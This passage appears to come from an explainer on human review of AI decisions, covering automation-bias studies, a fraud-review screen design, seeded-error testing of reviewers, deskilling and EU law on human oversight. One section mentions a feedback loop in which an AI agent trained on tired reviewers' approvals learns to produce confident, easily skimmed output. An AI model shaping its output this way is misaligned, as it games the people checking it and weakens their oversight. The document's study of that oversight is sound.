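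The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could explain some of the decline, although the stable first answers suggest it explains little. The mismatched displays make the last block harder to interpret, because they may have confused participants as well as warned them. Participants also had little information about the patient and could not examine the patient, so they could do little about a disagreement except replay the recording.

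### Why studies of order disagree

Other recent results favour having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025; published in Nature Medicine in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues had 623 laypeople distinguish melanoma from harmless moles and 153 primary care physicians diagnose a wider range of skin conditions, all from photographs. When the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they had seen its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, Xu says that physicians deferred particularly strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

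Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no such disadvantage in seeing the AI's analysis first. They gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own answers first scored 82% after seeing the AI's. With conventional resources alone, clinicians scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. But for the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored nine points higher than those who answered first, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

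The two studies conflict less than they appear to. If seeing the AI's answer first makes people follow it more often, whether it is right or wrong, this corrects some errors in cases where only the AI would have been right and creates some where only the person would have been right. The share of cases where only the AI is right, minus the share where only the person is right, equals the AI's accuracy minus the person's. Following the AI more often therefore raises accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the person and lowers it if the AI is less accurate.

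In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone averaged 87% and clinicians without it averaged 75%, so more deference to the AI should have helped. The result from Xu and colleagues concerns cases where the AI was wrong, so more deference could only do harm. The AI is right on 70% of the bank's doubtful payments (band B). If analysts working alone were right on 85% of them, the bank would want them to defer less, which is a reason to have them judge each payment before seeing the AI's answer.

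The heart-sound experiment doesn't fit this explanation. From the second block on, the AI was less accurate than the participants' first answers, so judging first should have protected them. But they had heard that the AI was far more accurate than it was, and they had few ways to settle a disagreement. Everett and colleagues' system listed where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, gave evidence for and against each diagnosis, and let clinicians question it further. A first answer is probably more useful if the reviewer can examine a disagreement and not just doubt that answer.

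Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 experiment by Cao and others in which the AI's suggestion influenced people more when they had less time for the final decision. People relied more on their own judgment when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. Asking reviewers to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion may therefore help little if they have only a few seconds to look at the case.

The order can also influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the AI had received the clinician's answers first, but in only 3% of cases where the AI went first. An AI that has received the reviewer's answer may repeat it, so the AI should produce its verdict before receiving that answer.

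### Explanations that persuade

An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, although people often expect it to expose the error. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned laypeople to four versions of the same diagnostic help. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy changed with each version, compared with judging alone.

| What the AI provided | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
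|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction and a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and a language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's explanations had the largest effect in both directions. The model was used to justify predictions another model had already made, so it produced reasons for wrong predictions as well as right ones. For a harmless mole that the AI had classified as melanoma, it described irregularities in shape, colour and border that matched the textbook signs of cancer. When the AI was right, participants found the explanations persuasive even if dermatologists had rated their quality as low.

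Laypeople still did best overall with the language model's explanation, because the AI was right about ten of every 12 images. Compared with the prediction alone, the explanation raised their accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the explanation would help overall whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, including in band B, where it would add about 1.4 points. A persuasive explanation may therefore improve the overall accuracy of reviewers who know little about the subject, but it does so by making them defer to the AI more, so they catch fewer of its errors.

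Experts responded differently. Wrong suggestions did not reduce the physicians' accuracy. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that they did best with only the prediction and gained least from the language model's explanations. Xu suggests that physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while laypeople use it to form an opinion. The physicians had a much harder task (without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time), so their results are not directly comparable with the laypeople's. But 320 medical students who did the physicians' task were more likely than experienced doctors to defer to wrong advice, which supports Xu's interpretation.

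Explanations can mislead professionals too. Romeo and Conti describe a study of 92 radiologists in which heat maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but led to overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. Other studies in their review found that complicated explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. They conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate, and that getting people to check for themselves is more promising.

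Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied the psychological process by which explanations might mislead people. They asked 200 people whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than 15,000 dollars. Participants gave an initial answer and could change it after seeing the AI's. About half also saw how much each feature of the car contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time.

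On average, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and a wrong answer to a correct one 0.6 times. They would have done better to ignore the AI, and giving an initial answer did not stop them from following it. Participants who found the AI more transparent tended to think it more competent and hold it more responsible for the result, and both views were associated with more harmful changes. But among participants with similar views on both, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer harmful changes.

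This is a plausible account of how explanations could both help and harm, but the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, not the attitudes. The correlation between receiving explanations and making harmful changes was 0.105, which could easily be chance with 200 people, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations caused more errors.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

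In a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. As Romeo and Conti report, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to use. People weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, so they check more when an explanation makes checking quick.

This helps explain why the dermatology explanations didn't protect laypeople. Pointing out a mole's irregular border doesn't help an untrained person much, because they still have to judge whether it is irregular enough to suggest cancer. An expert can make that judgment quickly. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with the AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, weighting melanomas and harmless moles equally. With the explanations, 34 dermatologists improved,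 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that how far clinicians defer to AI varies with the user and the task, and that judging whether they were right to defer means looking at how good the advice was and why they accepted it. Designers can therefore ask what each explanation lets the reviewer check and how long the check would take. A reviewer can quickly check "The customer paid this firm in April" if it comes with a link to the payment, but checking "The transaction is consistent with the customer's normal behaviour" means reading the whole account history.

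### Warnings and nudges

A warning takes much less work to provide than an explanation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which participants sorted images of fictitious tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI misclassified one image in six, always those with one particular mix of dark and light cells. The table gives participants' error rates on those images while the AI was on.

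| Experiment and message | Errors with the message | Errors with AI but no message | Errors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 1: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3: Same message as in experiment 2 | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The first two experiments look encouraging. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy, although the difference between 13% and 20% could be chance. In the third experiment, which repeated the second with an additional group, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People without AI made very few errors on the same images, so the AI was misleading people about something they could easily see.

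After the researchers switched the AI off in the third experiment, participants who had not been warned still made its characteristic error on 24% of the relevant images, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for those who had never had AI help. A warning may therefore do more to keep reviewers from repeating an AI's mistakes later than to help them catch those mistakes at the time.

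In the first experiment, participants who were given no error rate for the AI made the most errors, even though their estimate afterwards, 22%, was closer to the truth than either of the other groups' estimates. Not knowing the error rate was therefore not the main problem, since a reviewer can know how often an AI is wrong without knowing which of its answers to reject.

A signal about the individual case might help reviewers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in using AI. The physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, as they had for one group in Qazi and colleagues' 2025 trial.

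Physicians in the treatment group learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light, both based on the average rating of three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the recommendations.

The trial tested the benchmark figure and the case-by-case signal together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The case-by-case signal seems likely to have contributed more, since the general warning achieved so little in Vicente and Matute's third experiment. The signal is in effect a second opinion from other AI models, so it will fail if they make the same mistake as the first. A green light beside a wrong recommendation could then make the reviewer more confident in it. The overall score also doesn't show whether physicians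 rejected more wrong recommendations, accepted more correct ones, or both.

Reminding reviewers of their responsibility has less support. Matschak and colleagues suggest adding a line such as "Final decision authority remains with you", but did not test it. In a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and others, covered in Romeo and Conti's review, emphasising responsibility had no significant effect on how thoroughly people checked an AI's recommendations. Telling them about possible errors in the system did make them check more.

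### Records, summaries and whole plans

An AI's summary saves reading time, but it also lets the AI choose what the reviewer sees. For instance, the system's reasons for approving the roofing payment left out the new account number. Showing the original records lets the reviewer notice an omission, although the reviewer can also miss an important fact in long records.

The closest evidence in Romeo and Conti's review also comes from Kupfer's experiment, in which 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Some saw a single matching score, while others saw separate scores for education, skills and personality. People with the single score spent less time examining the dashboard, which suggests that condensing information reduces checking, but their decisions were not significantly worse. Both versions showed AI scores, so the experiment didn't compare a summary with original documents.

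A practical compromise is to separate choosing the facts from summarising them. The bank can draw up a fixed list of facts that analysts need, such as whether the payee's account number has changed, and have ordinary software copy them from the records for every payment. This prevents the AI from leaving out a listed fact that seems unimportant. The list will still miss whatever the bank didn't think to include, so the analyst also needs access to the full records.

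Designers must also decide how much a reviewer sees at once. Suppose eight customers each pay a different builder on the same day, and all eight invoices give the same new account number. An analyst who sees only one of the payments might think the builder had changed banks, but all eight together are strong evidence of fraud. The bank could group payments by the receiving account before sending them for review.

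For an AI agent, the equivalent is to review the whole plan instead of each step. Suppose an agent that handles fraud cases proposes to release a payment to a builder, write to the customer and close the case. Each step may look reasonable on its own, but a reviewer who sees the full list can notice that nobody will contact the builder. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, which may mean that they read plans more carefully.

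Approving a plan has a different weakness, since the agent may depart from it or learn something halfway that makes the remaining steps unwise. Matschak and colleagues argue that people need to see an agent's intermediate actions and how uncertainty builds up, and need a chance to intervene before anything consequential happens. Their experiment with car prices did not test this. A reasonable design would ask a person to approve the plan, and ask again if the agent changes it or reaches an irreversible step.

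### A review screen for a doubtful payment

The system has already classified the roofing payment, in band B, as legitimate, but the analyst can't see this yet. The screen first shows the fixed list of facts: the customer's phone is the usual one, the password was correct, the customer paid the same firm in April, and the firm's account number has changed since then. Links to the full records and any other recent payments to the new account appear below the list.

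The analyst can choose "legitimate" or "fraud", and chooses "fraud" because of the new account number. The screen then shows the system's verdict and how often verdicts of this kind have been wrong (30 of the last 100 that the bank checked). It also lists the system's three reasons, each with a link to the relevant record, but gives no written argument for the verdict.

Because the analyst and the system disagree, the screen prompts the analyst to make one more check before either answer can take effect. It suggests calling the roofing firm on the number the bank had on file before the account changed. The firm says it never changed banks, so the analyst blocks the payment.

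| Element of the screen | Purpose | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of facts from the records | Keeps the AI from choosing what the analyst sees | Untested |
| Other payments to the same account | Reveals patterns across customers | Untested |
| Analyst answers before seeing the verdict | Reduces deference to wrong verdicts and provides data for monitoring | Mixed: Xu and colleagues support it, but Schlicker and colleagues found no benefit; monitoring use untested |
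| System reaches its verdict without the analyst's answer | Keeps the second opinion independent | Overlap in diagnoses reported by Everett and colleagues |
| Recent error rate, stated as errors | Avoids an outdated claim of high accuracy | Weak: mixed results in Vicente and Matute; updating the figure is untested |
| Link from each reason to a record | Makes checking quicker | Maze experiment described by Romeo and Conti; untested on payments |
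| No written argument for the verdict | Avoids persuading without informing | Physicians in Xu and colleagues did best with the prediction alone |
| Further check after a disagreement | Gives the analyst something to do besides doubt their own answer | Untested |

The screen has no traffic light. The bank chose the payments in band B for their similar probabilities, so a light based on the system's own probability would give nearly all of them the same colour. A light based on other models, as in the trial by Qazi and colleagues, could distinguish between them, but the bank would first have to measure how often those models make the same errors as the system.

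Suppose recording a first answer adds one minute to each review. That minute costs 1.25 euros at the bank's rates, so the step pays for itself if it raises accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, which is about three more correct decisions a day among 250 payments.

The further checks cost more. If analysts alone are right 85% of the time, the system is right 70% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 36% of payments, or 90 a day. Spending four more minutes on each would cost 450 euros a day. The analysts' first answers would be wrong in about 26 of the 90, so the checks would be worthwhile if they corrected at least five of those errors without introducing new ones. On another 11 payments a day, the analyst and the system would make the same mistake, and because they agreed, the screen would not prompt a further check. That number would be higher if the same facts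 tend to mislead both.

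## Testing, staffing and training the reviewers

Analysts may fail to check payments even when the screen is well designed. The bank's software records every click, so a manager will probably see the approval and override rates first. A manager can tell little from these rates alone about how many errors the analysts catch.

### What an override rate can show

A reviewer can correct an AI's error only by overriding its verdict, so the number of errors caught can't exceed the number of overrides. It follows that

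catch rate ≤ override rate / AI's error rate.

In band B, the doubtful payments that go to the analysts, the AI is wrong 30% of the time. If the analysts override 3% of its verdicts, they catch at most one error in ten, but they must correct at least one in six for the reviews to be worthwhile. On 250 payments a day, that is seven or eight overrides for 75 errors. The true catch rate may be lower, because some overrides may have replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

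A high override rate doesn't prove that analysts are checking well either. Analysts who overrode 30% of the verdicts would match the AI's error rate, but all 75 verdicts they overrode could have been correct.

The limit works only if the bank knows the AI's error rate from other evidence. Otherwise, a 3% override rate could mean that the analysts catch every error made by an AI that is wrong 3% of the time, or a tenth of the errors made by an AI that is wrong 30% of the time. The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts was ambiguous for the same reason.

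If the bank estimated the error rate from the overrides, it would conclude that its AI is 97% accurate in band B, when the real figure is 70%. If it then retrained the system on the reviewed decisions, at least 67 wrong verdicts a day would enter the training data as correct. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI agents, in which a system trained on the approvals of tired reviewers learns to produce confident, easily skimmed output.

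Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for changes over time, such as review times that fall while approvals stay constant, or disagreement with the AI that declines as cases become more complex. These changes are good reasons to investigate, although disagreement also declines when the AI improves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on it. An analyst whose review times are tracked, for example, can easily keep a file open for four minutes without reading it.

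### Seeded errors, blind review and unassisted reviewers

The bank measures the catch rate directly by seeding the analysts' queue with known errors. Each day it adds five past payments that the system classified as legitimate but that later proved fraudulent. The software records whether the analyst overturns each verdict, and no money moves.

Ordinary samples often contain too few errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate reliably. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 items has two defects, so a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points. A tester can add more defects, but then has to reweight the results to match the mix of errors in ordinary work. Suppose half the bank's seeded errors are false invoices, of which analysts catch 40%, and half are stolen phones, of which they catch 80%. The simple average is 60%. If only a tenth of real errors are false invoices and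 the rest are stolen phones, the catch rate in ordinary work is about 76%.

The bank can seed only the kinds of error it has already discovered. A blind second review can find others because it uses current cases. A second analyst does a full analysis of a random sample of reviewed payments, without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. Twenty payments a day would take four hours and cost 300 euros. When the two analysts disagree, someone has to investigate further, since the second may be the one who is wrong. The test can also overstate accuracy, because the same convincing invoice may have fooled both analysts.

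Neither test shows why reviewers miss errors. To find out, the bank can randomly assign some payments to analysts who never see the AI's verdict, then compare how many of the frauds that the AI called legitimate each group recognises. If unassisted analysts recognise 80% of them and assisted analysts 60%, seeing the verdict is making analysts miss frauds. If both groups recognise 60%, the cases are hard, and better information would help more than warnings about trusting the AI. Skitka's flight experiment had a comparison group of this kind.

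### Ability and readiness to overrule

A catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer can raise it by overruling more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard method in research on perception, separates the ability to tell wrong verdicts from right ones from the readiness to overrule. It needs two rates: H, the share of wrong verdicts that the reviewer overturns, and F, the share of correct verdicts that the reviewer overturns. Then

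ability: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to overrule: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often has a d′ of zero. The formulas assume that a reviewer's suspicion follows bell curves of the same width for right and wrong verdicts, which is only roughly true of real people.

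Suppose the bank tests three analysts on both wrong and correct verdicts. The last column shows how many errors each analyst would remove from a day's 250 payments in band B, minus the new errors they would create.

| Analyst | Wrong verdicts overturned | Correct verdicts overturned | Ability (d′) | Reluctance (c) | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 27.5 |
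| Marek | 80% | 24% | 1.5 | −0.1 | 18 |
| Petra | 60% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.0 | −25 |

A test that used only seeded errors would give Ines and Petra the same score, although Petra makes the bank's decisions worse. Petra needs training or better information. Marek is as able as Ines but overrules more readily. Each day he catches 15 more frauds than she does and blocks about 25 more legitimate payments. If a missed fraud costs more than about 1.6 times as much as a needless block, Marek's approach is better, and Ines should overrule more often.

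Such differences are common in airport security. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 people who inspected X-ray images of cabin baggage. Their alarm rates when the software had inserted no test image ranged from 0% to 19%. Some of those alarms will have been for real prohibited items. But false alarm rates also varied widely in a second group of 74 screeners, who saw test images of harmless bags as well.

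### How many seeded errors a test needs

If analysts catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) = 0.14,

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. To narrow the margin to five points, the bank would need about 369 seeded errors, or 74 days' worth at five a day. The reviews themselves would cost only 1,845 euros, so patience is the main requirement. The bank could seed more each day, but analysts would then meet errors more often than they do in ordinary work and might look harder.

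These figures describe the team as a whole. Comparing individual analysts takes much longer because each sees only some of the seeded errors. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many test images are needed to compare airport screeners fairly. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck.

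| Reliability | Suggested use | Test images per screener, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 125 |
| 0.8 | Decisions that affect the individual | 214 |
| 0.9 | Ideal for such decisions | 481 |

If three analysts shared the bank's five seeded errors a day, each would need about 128 working days to see 214 of them, assuming the analysts differ as much as the screeners did. Missing three of eight seeded errors in one week is mostly bad luck, which makes it a poor reason for a manager to reprimand someone.

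### What airports learned from false threats

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors. Their X-ray machines typically add pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software put it there. If so, the screener inspects the bag again without the false image. Otherwise, staff examine the bag further. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle of seeding errors to before airport screening, citing Broadbent's 1964 remarks about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

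The false threats make threats appear more often, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare targets, and they give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Airports also use the results to judge performance. Under EU rules, screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum must get more training and pass a test before they return to work.

Buser and colleagues checked whether performance on false threats predicts performance on real objects. They used about 1.2 million responses from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to smuggle prohibited items in their bags. Screeners who spotted more false threats also did better in the covert tests. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on false threats was associated with almost 50% higher odds of finding the smuggled item.

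The covert tests were harder, though. Screeners found 79% of the smuggled items, while their average detection rate for false threats rose to around 90% over the four years. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise images they had seen before. As scores bunched near the top, the test also became worse at distinguishing between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

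Some false threats also look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 images and found 34% of them unrealistic. A bomb might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. Screeners found 65% of images with loose items in a tray unrealistic, but only 8% of those with a bag.

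Artifacts in threat image projection probably have a limited effect on screeners' scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that threats lying at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to spot. They estimate that without these odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

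Knowing about the test can change behaviour in less obvious ways. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only projected images of threats may assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it added nothing. An airport can counter this with frequent covert tests, which give screeners a reason to expect real objects too. All the screeners in the study knew they were being monitored, so we can't tell from it how much harder they looked as a result. The bank should therefore treat its catch rate on seeded errors as a probable upper estimate and check it against blind second reviews.

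The bank can avoid the odd-looking images by using whole past cases as tests. But an analyst who phones the customer about a seeded payment would discover the test or alarm someone whose case closed a year ago. The software could intercept the call and supply the answer the customer gave at the time. The tests could also include past payments that the AI judged correctly, to measure how often analysts overturn correct decisions.

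### Hours for the queue

Verifying 250 cases a day at four minutes each takes about 17 hours. Analyzing them in full at 12 minutes each takes 50 hours. If analysts spend six hours of a shift on cases and the rest on breaks, meetings and training, the bank needs about three people for verification or eight or nine for full analysis.

Suppose it provides only ten hours. The analysts can give 150 payments the full four minutes and leave 100 unreviewed, or give all 250 an average of 2.4 minutes. They may well hurry, because their manager can see an unfinished queue but not a superficial check.

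In the earlier example, analysts who were 85% accurate saved the bank 15 euros in errors on each payment they reviewed. Checking 150 payments at 4 minutes each therefore saves 2,250 euros. Checking all 250 at 2.4 minutes each saves as much only if the analysts save 9 euros per payment, which requires 79% accuracy. If the faster pace lowers their accuracy by more than six points, they should check fewer payments and let the AI's verdict stand on the rest, starting with those where an error would cost least. The bank can test whether accuracy falls that far by seeding errors among the payments.

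Long sessions may also reduce accuracy. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which airport screeners' detection of false threats declined after ten minutes when the workload was high. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes. Payment files are very different from X-ray images, so the bank shouldn't copy those intervals. It can, however, compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift.

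### Losing the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise the task and the less they know about the current situation. Yet they have to take over when the system fails, often in rare and difficult cases. An analyst who has verified the AI's verdicts for two years may struggle to analyse a new kind of fraud from the records alone, and one who joined after the AI arrived may never have learned how.

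A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues gave this argument some direct support. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that marks possible growths during the examination, but doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the study covered 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

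The six-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. But nobody randomly assigned the procedures, and the patients or the season may have differed between the two periods. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off because they had got used to its help.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss of skill. Mori had also worked on the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

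| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with fewer than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed reliably from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the estimate doesn't rule out a fall of about five points, which would be nearly as large as the Polish loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. They may also have improved with practice over the two years or so, which could hide some loss.

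The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors used AI in some procedures but not in others during the same months, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear after doctors stop using AI. They also cite a study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though again the doctors may have been improving with experience.

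The Polish situation is the relevant one for an organisation that intends to keep its AI, because its reviewers will work with the system most days and without it only when it fails. Neither study settles how much skill a payments analyst would lose. Doctors who use this kind of AI still examine the whole colon themselves, while an analyst who only checks the AI's verdicts may stop doing much of the underlying work. The analyst could therefore lose more skill, but this is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

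### Practice, training and the power to refuse

In a position paper with no experiments of its own, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to oversee them. They list measures that developers and employers could take, but the evidence for these measures varies.

| Proposal | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's | Several experiments, with mixed results |
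| Seeded errors, with a break, a change of task or retraining after misses | Good evidence from airports that they measure skill; little on whether these responses restore it |
| Monitoring whether reviewers seek more information when stakes rise | The authors' own idea, untested |
| Monitoring whether the AI's style changes as reviewers tire | The authors' own idea, untested |
| Regular work without AI | The colonoscopy studies looked for a loss of skill and did not test this remedy |
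| Breaks, rotation and shared shifts | Indirect support from the decline in airport screening |
| Reviewers who gain nothing from approval, and no targets for volume | Plausible from what is known about incentives, but not tested as a package |

They recommend combining several measures, and note that breaks, rotation, seeded errors and audits don't depend on tired reviewers noticing that they are tired. This is a sensible reason to prefer these measures to reminders. They also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while the work is under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and the Norwegian results are a reason not to assume the worst.

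The bank could have analysts do some work without AI fairly cheaply. If they did a full analysis of 5% of the payments in band B without seeing the verdict, this would come to 12 or 13 payments a day. Each would cost 10 euros more than a verification, adding about 125 euros a day. If the bank chose these payments at random, it could also use the results for the comparison with unassisted reviewers, which would offset part of the cost.

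Training should use errors the bank's own AI has made, since general instruction only partly helped Skitka's students and did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. An analyst who has worked through ten false invoices from real cases at least knows to look at the account number. The bank can easily test whether this training improves the catch rate by training half the team first and comparing both halves on seeded errors that did not appear in the training.

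Skill is of little use if overruling the AI is difficult or has no effect. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, recommends that systems not penalise users for rejecting or questioning AI suggestions, and that organisations regularly reassess how much their staff rely on them. Extra work can also be a penalty, like the manager's approval proposed for Michigan's examiners when they disagreed with the computer. If an analyst with four minutes per payment has to write a ten-minute report to overrule a verdict, each report takes as long as two or three other reviews.

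Jarmak distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from one that stops the action. The reviewer's screen may not show the difference, so the bank should test it with a dummy payment. An analyst would reject the AI's verdict of "legitimate", and the bank would check at the end of the hour whether the money had left.

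## What the law counts as human review

Many laws impose extra duties on an organisation when a computer makes an important decision about someone. The organisation can often avoid those duties by involving a member of staff, so legislators and courts have had to settle how much that person must do.

Suppose a company receives 1,000 job applications. Software bought from a vendor scores each applicant and recommends rejecting the 800 with the lowest scores. A recruiter sees each name, score and recommendation, but not the application. Company policy lets the recruiter invite any of the 800 to an interview, but the recruiter accepts 792 of the recommendations. Whether the recruiter or the software rejected those 792 applicants depends partly on where the company operates.

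### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It covers decisions about an individual that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation can make such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, a law authorises it, or it is necessary for a contract with that person. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

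Article 22 doesn't say what human involvement would make a decision no longer "solely" automated. In guidelines from 2018, the European data protection authorities said they expect meaningful oversight by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. Courts take such guidelines seriously but don't have to follow them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) widened the reach of Article 22 in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A bank had refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across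 Sectors* quotes the court as saying that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court also reasoned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in people's legal protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency that had calculated the score.

Lawyers disagree about what this judgment means for a reviewer inside one organisation. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) take it to mean that a decision can be automatic if the earlier output was decisive, even when the responsible person had real power to decide otherwise. The judgment can also be read more narrowly, because the court was worried about a gap between two companies, and no such gap exists when one company both calculates the score and makes the decision. Until the court rules on such a case, an organisation would be unwise to assume that a reviewer's formal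 authority is enough.

The wording of Article 22 may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would make it easier to justify automatic decisions as necessary for a contract, so anyone relying on the article should check the current text.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, whether or not their decisions are automatic. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. The list of high-risk uses excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so it would not cover the hypothetical bank's payment system.

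As adopted in 2024, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider (usually the company that develops the system) to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

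Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the duty falls on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of the bias, such as workload. They argue that deployers should share the duty, because Article 26's requirement for competent and trained staff makes little sense otherwise.

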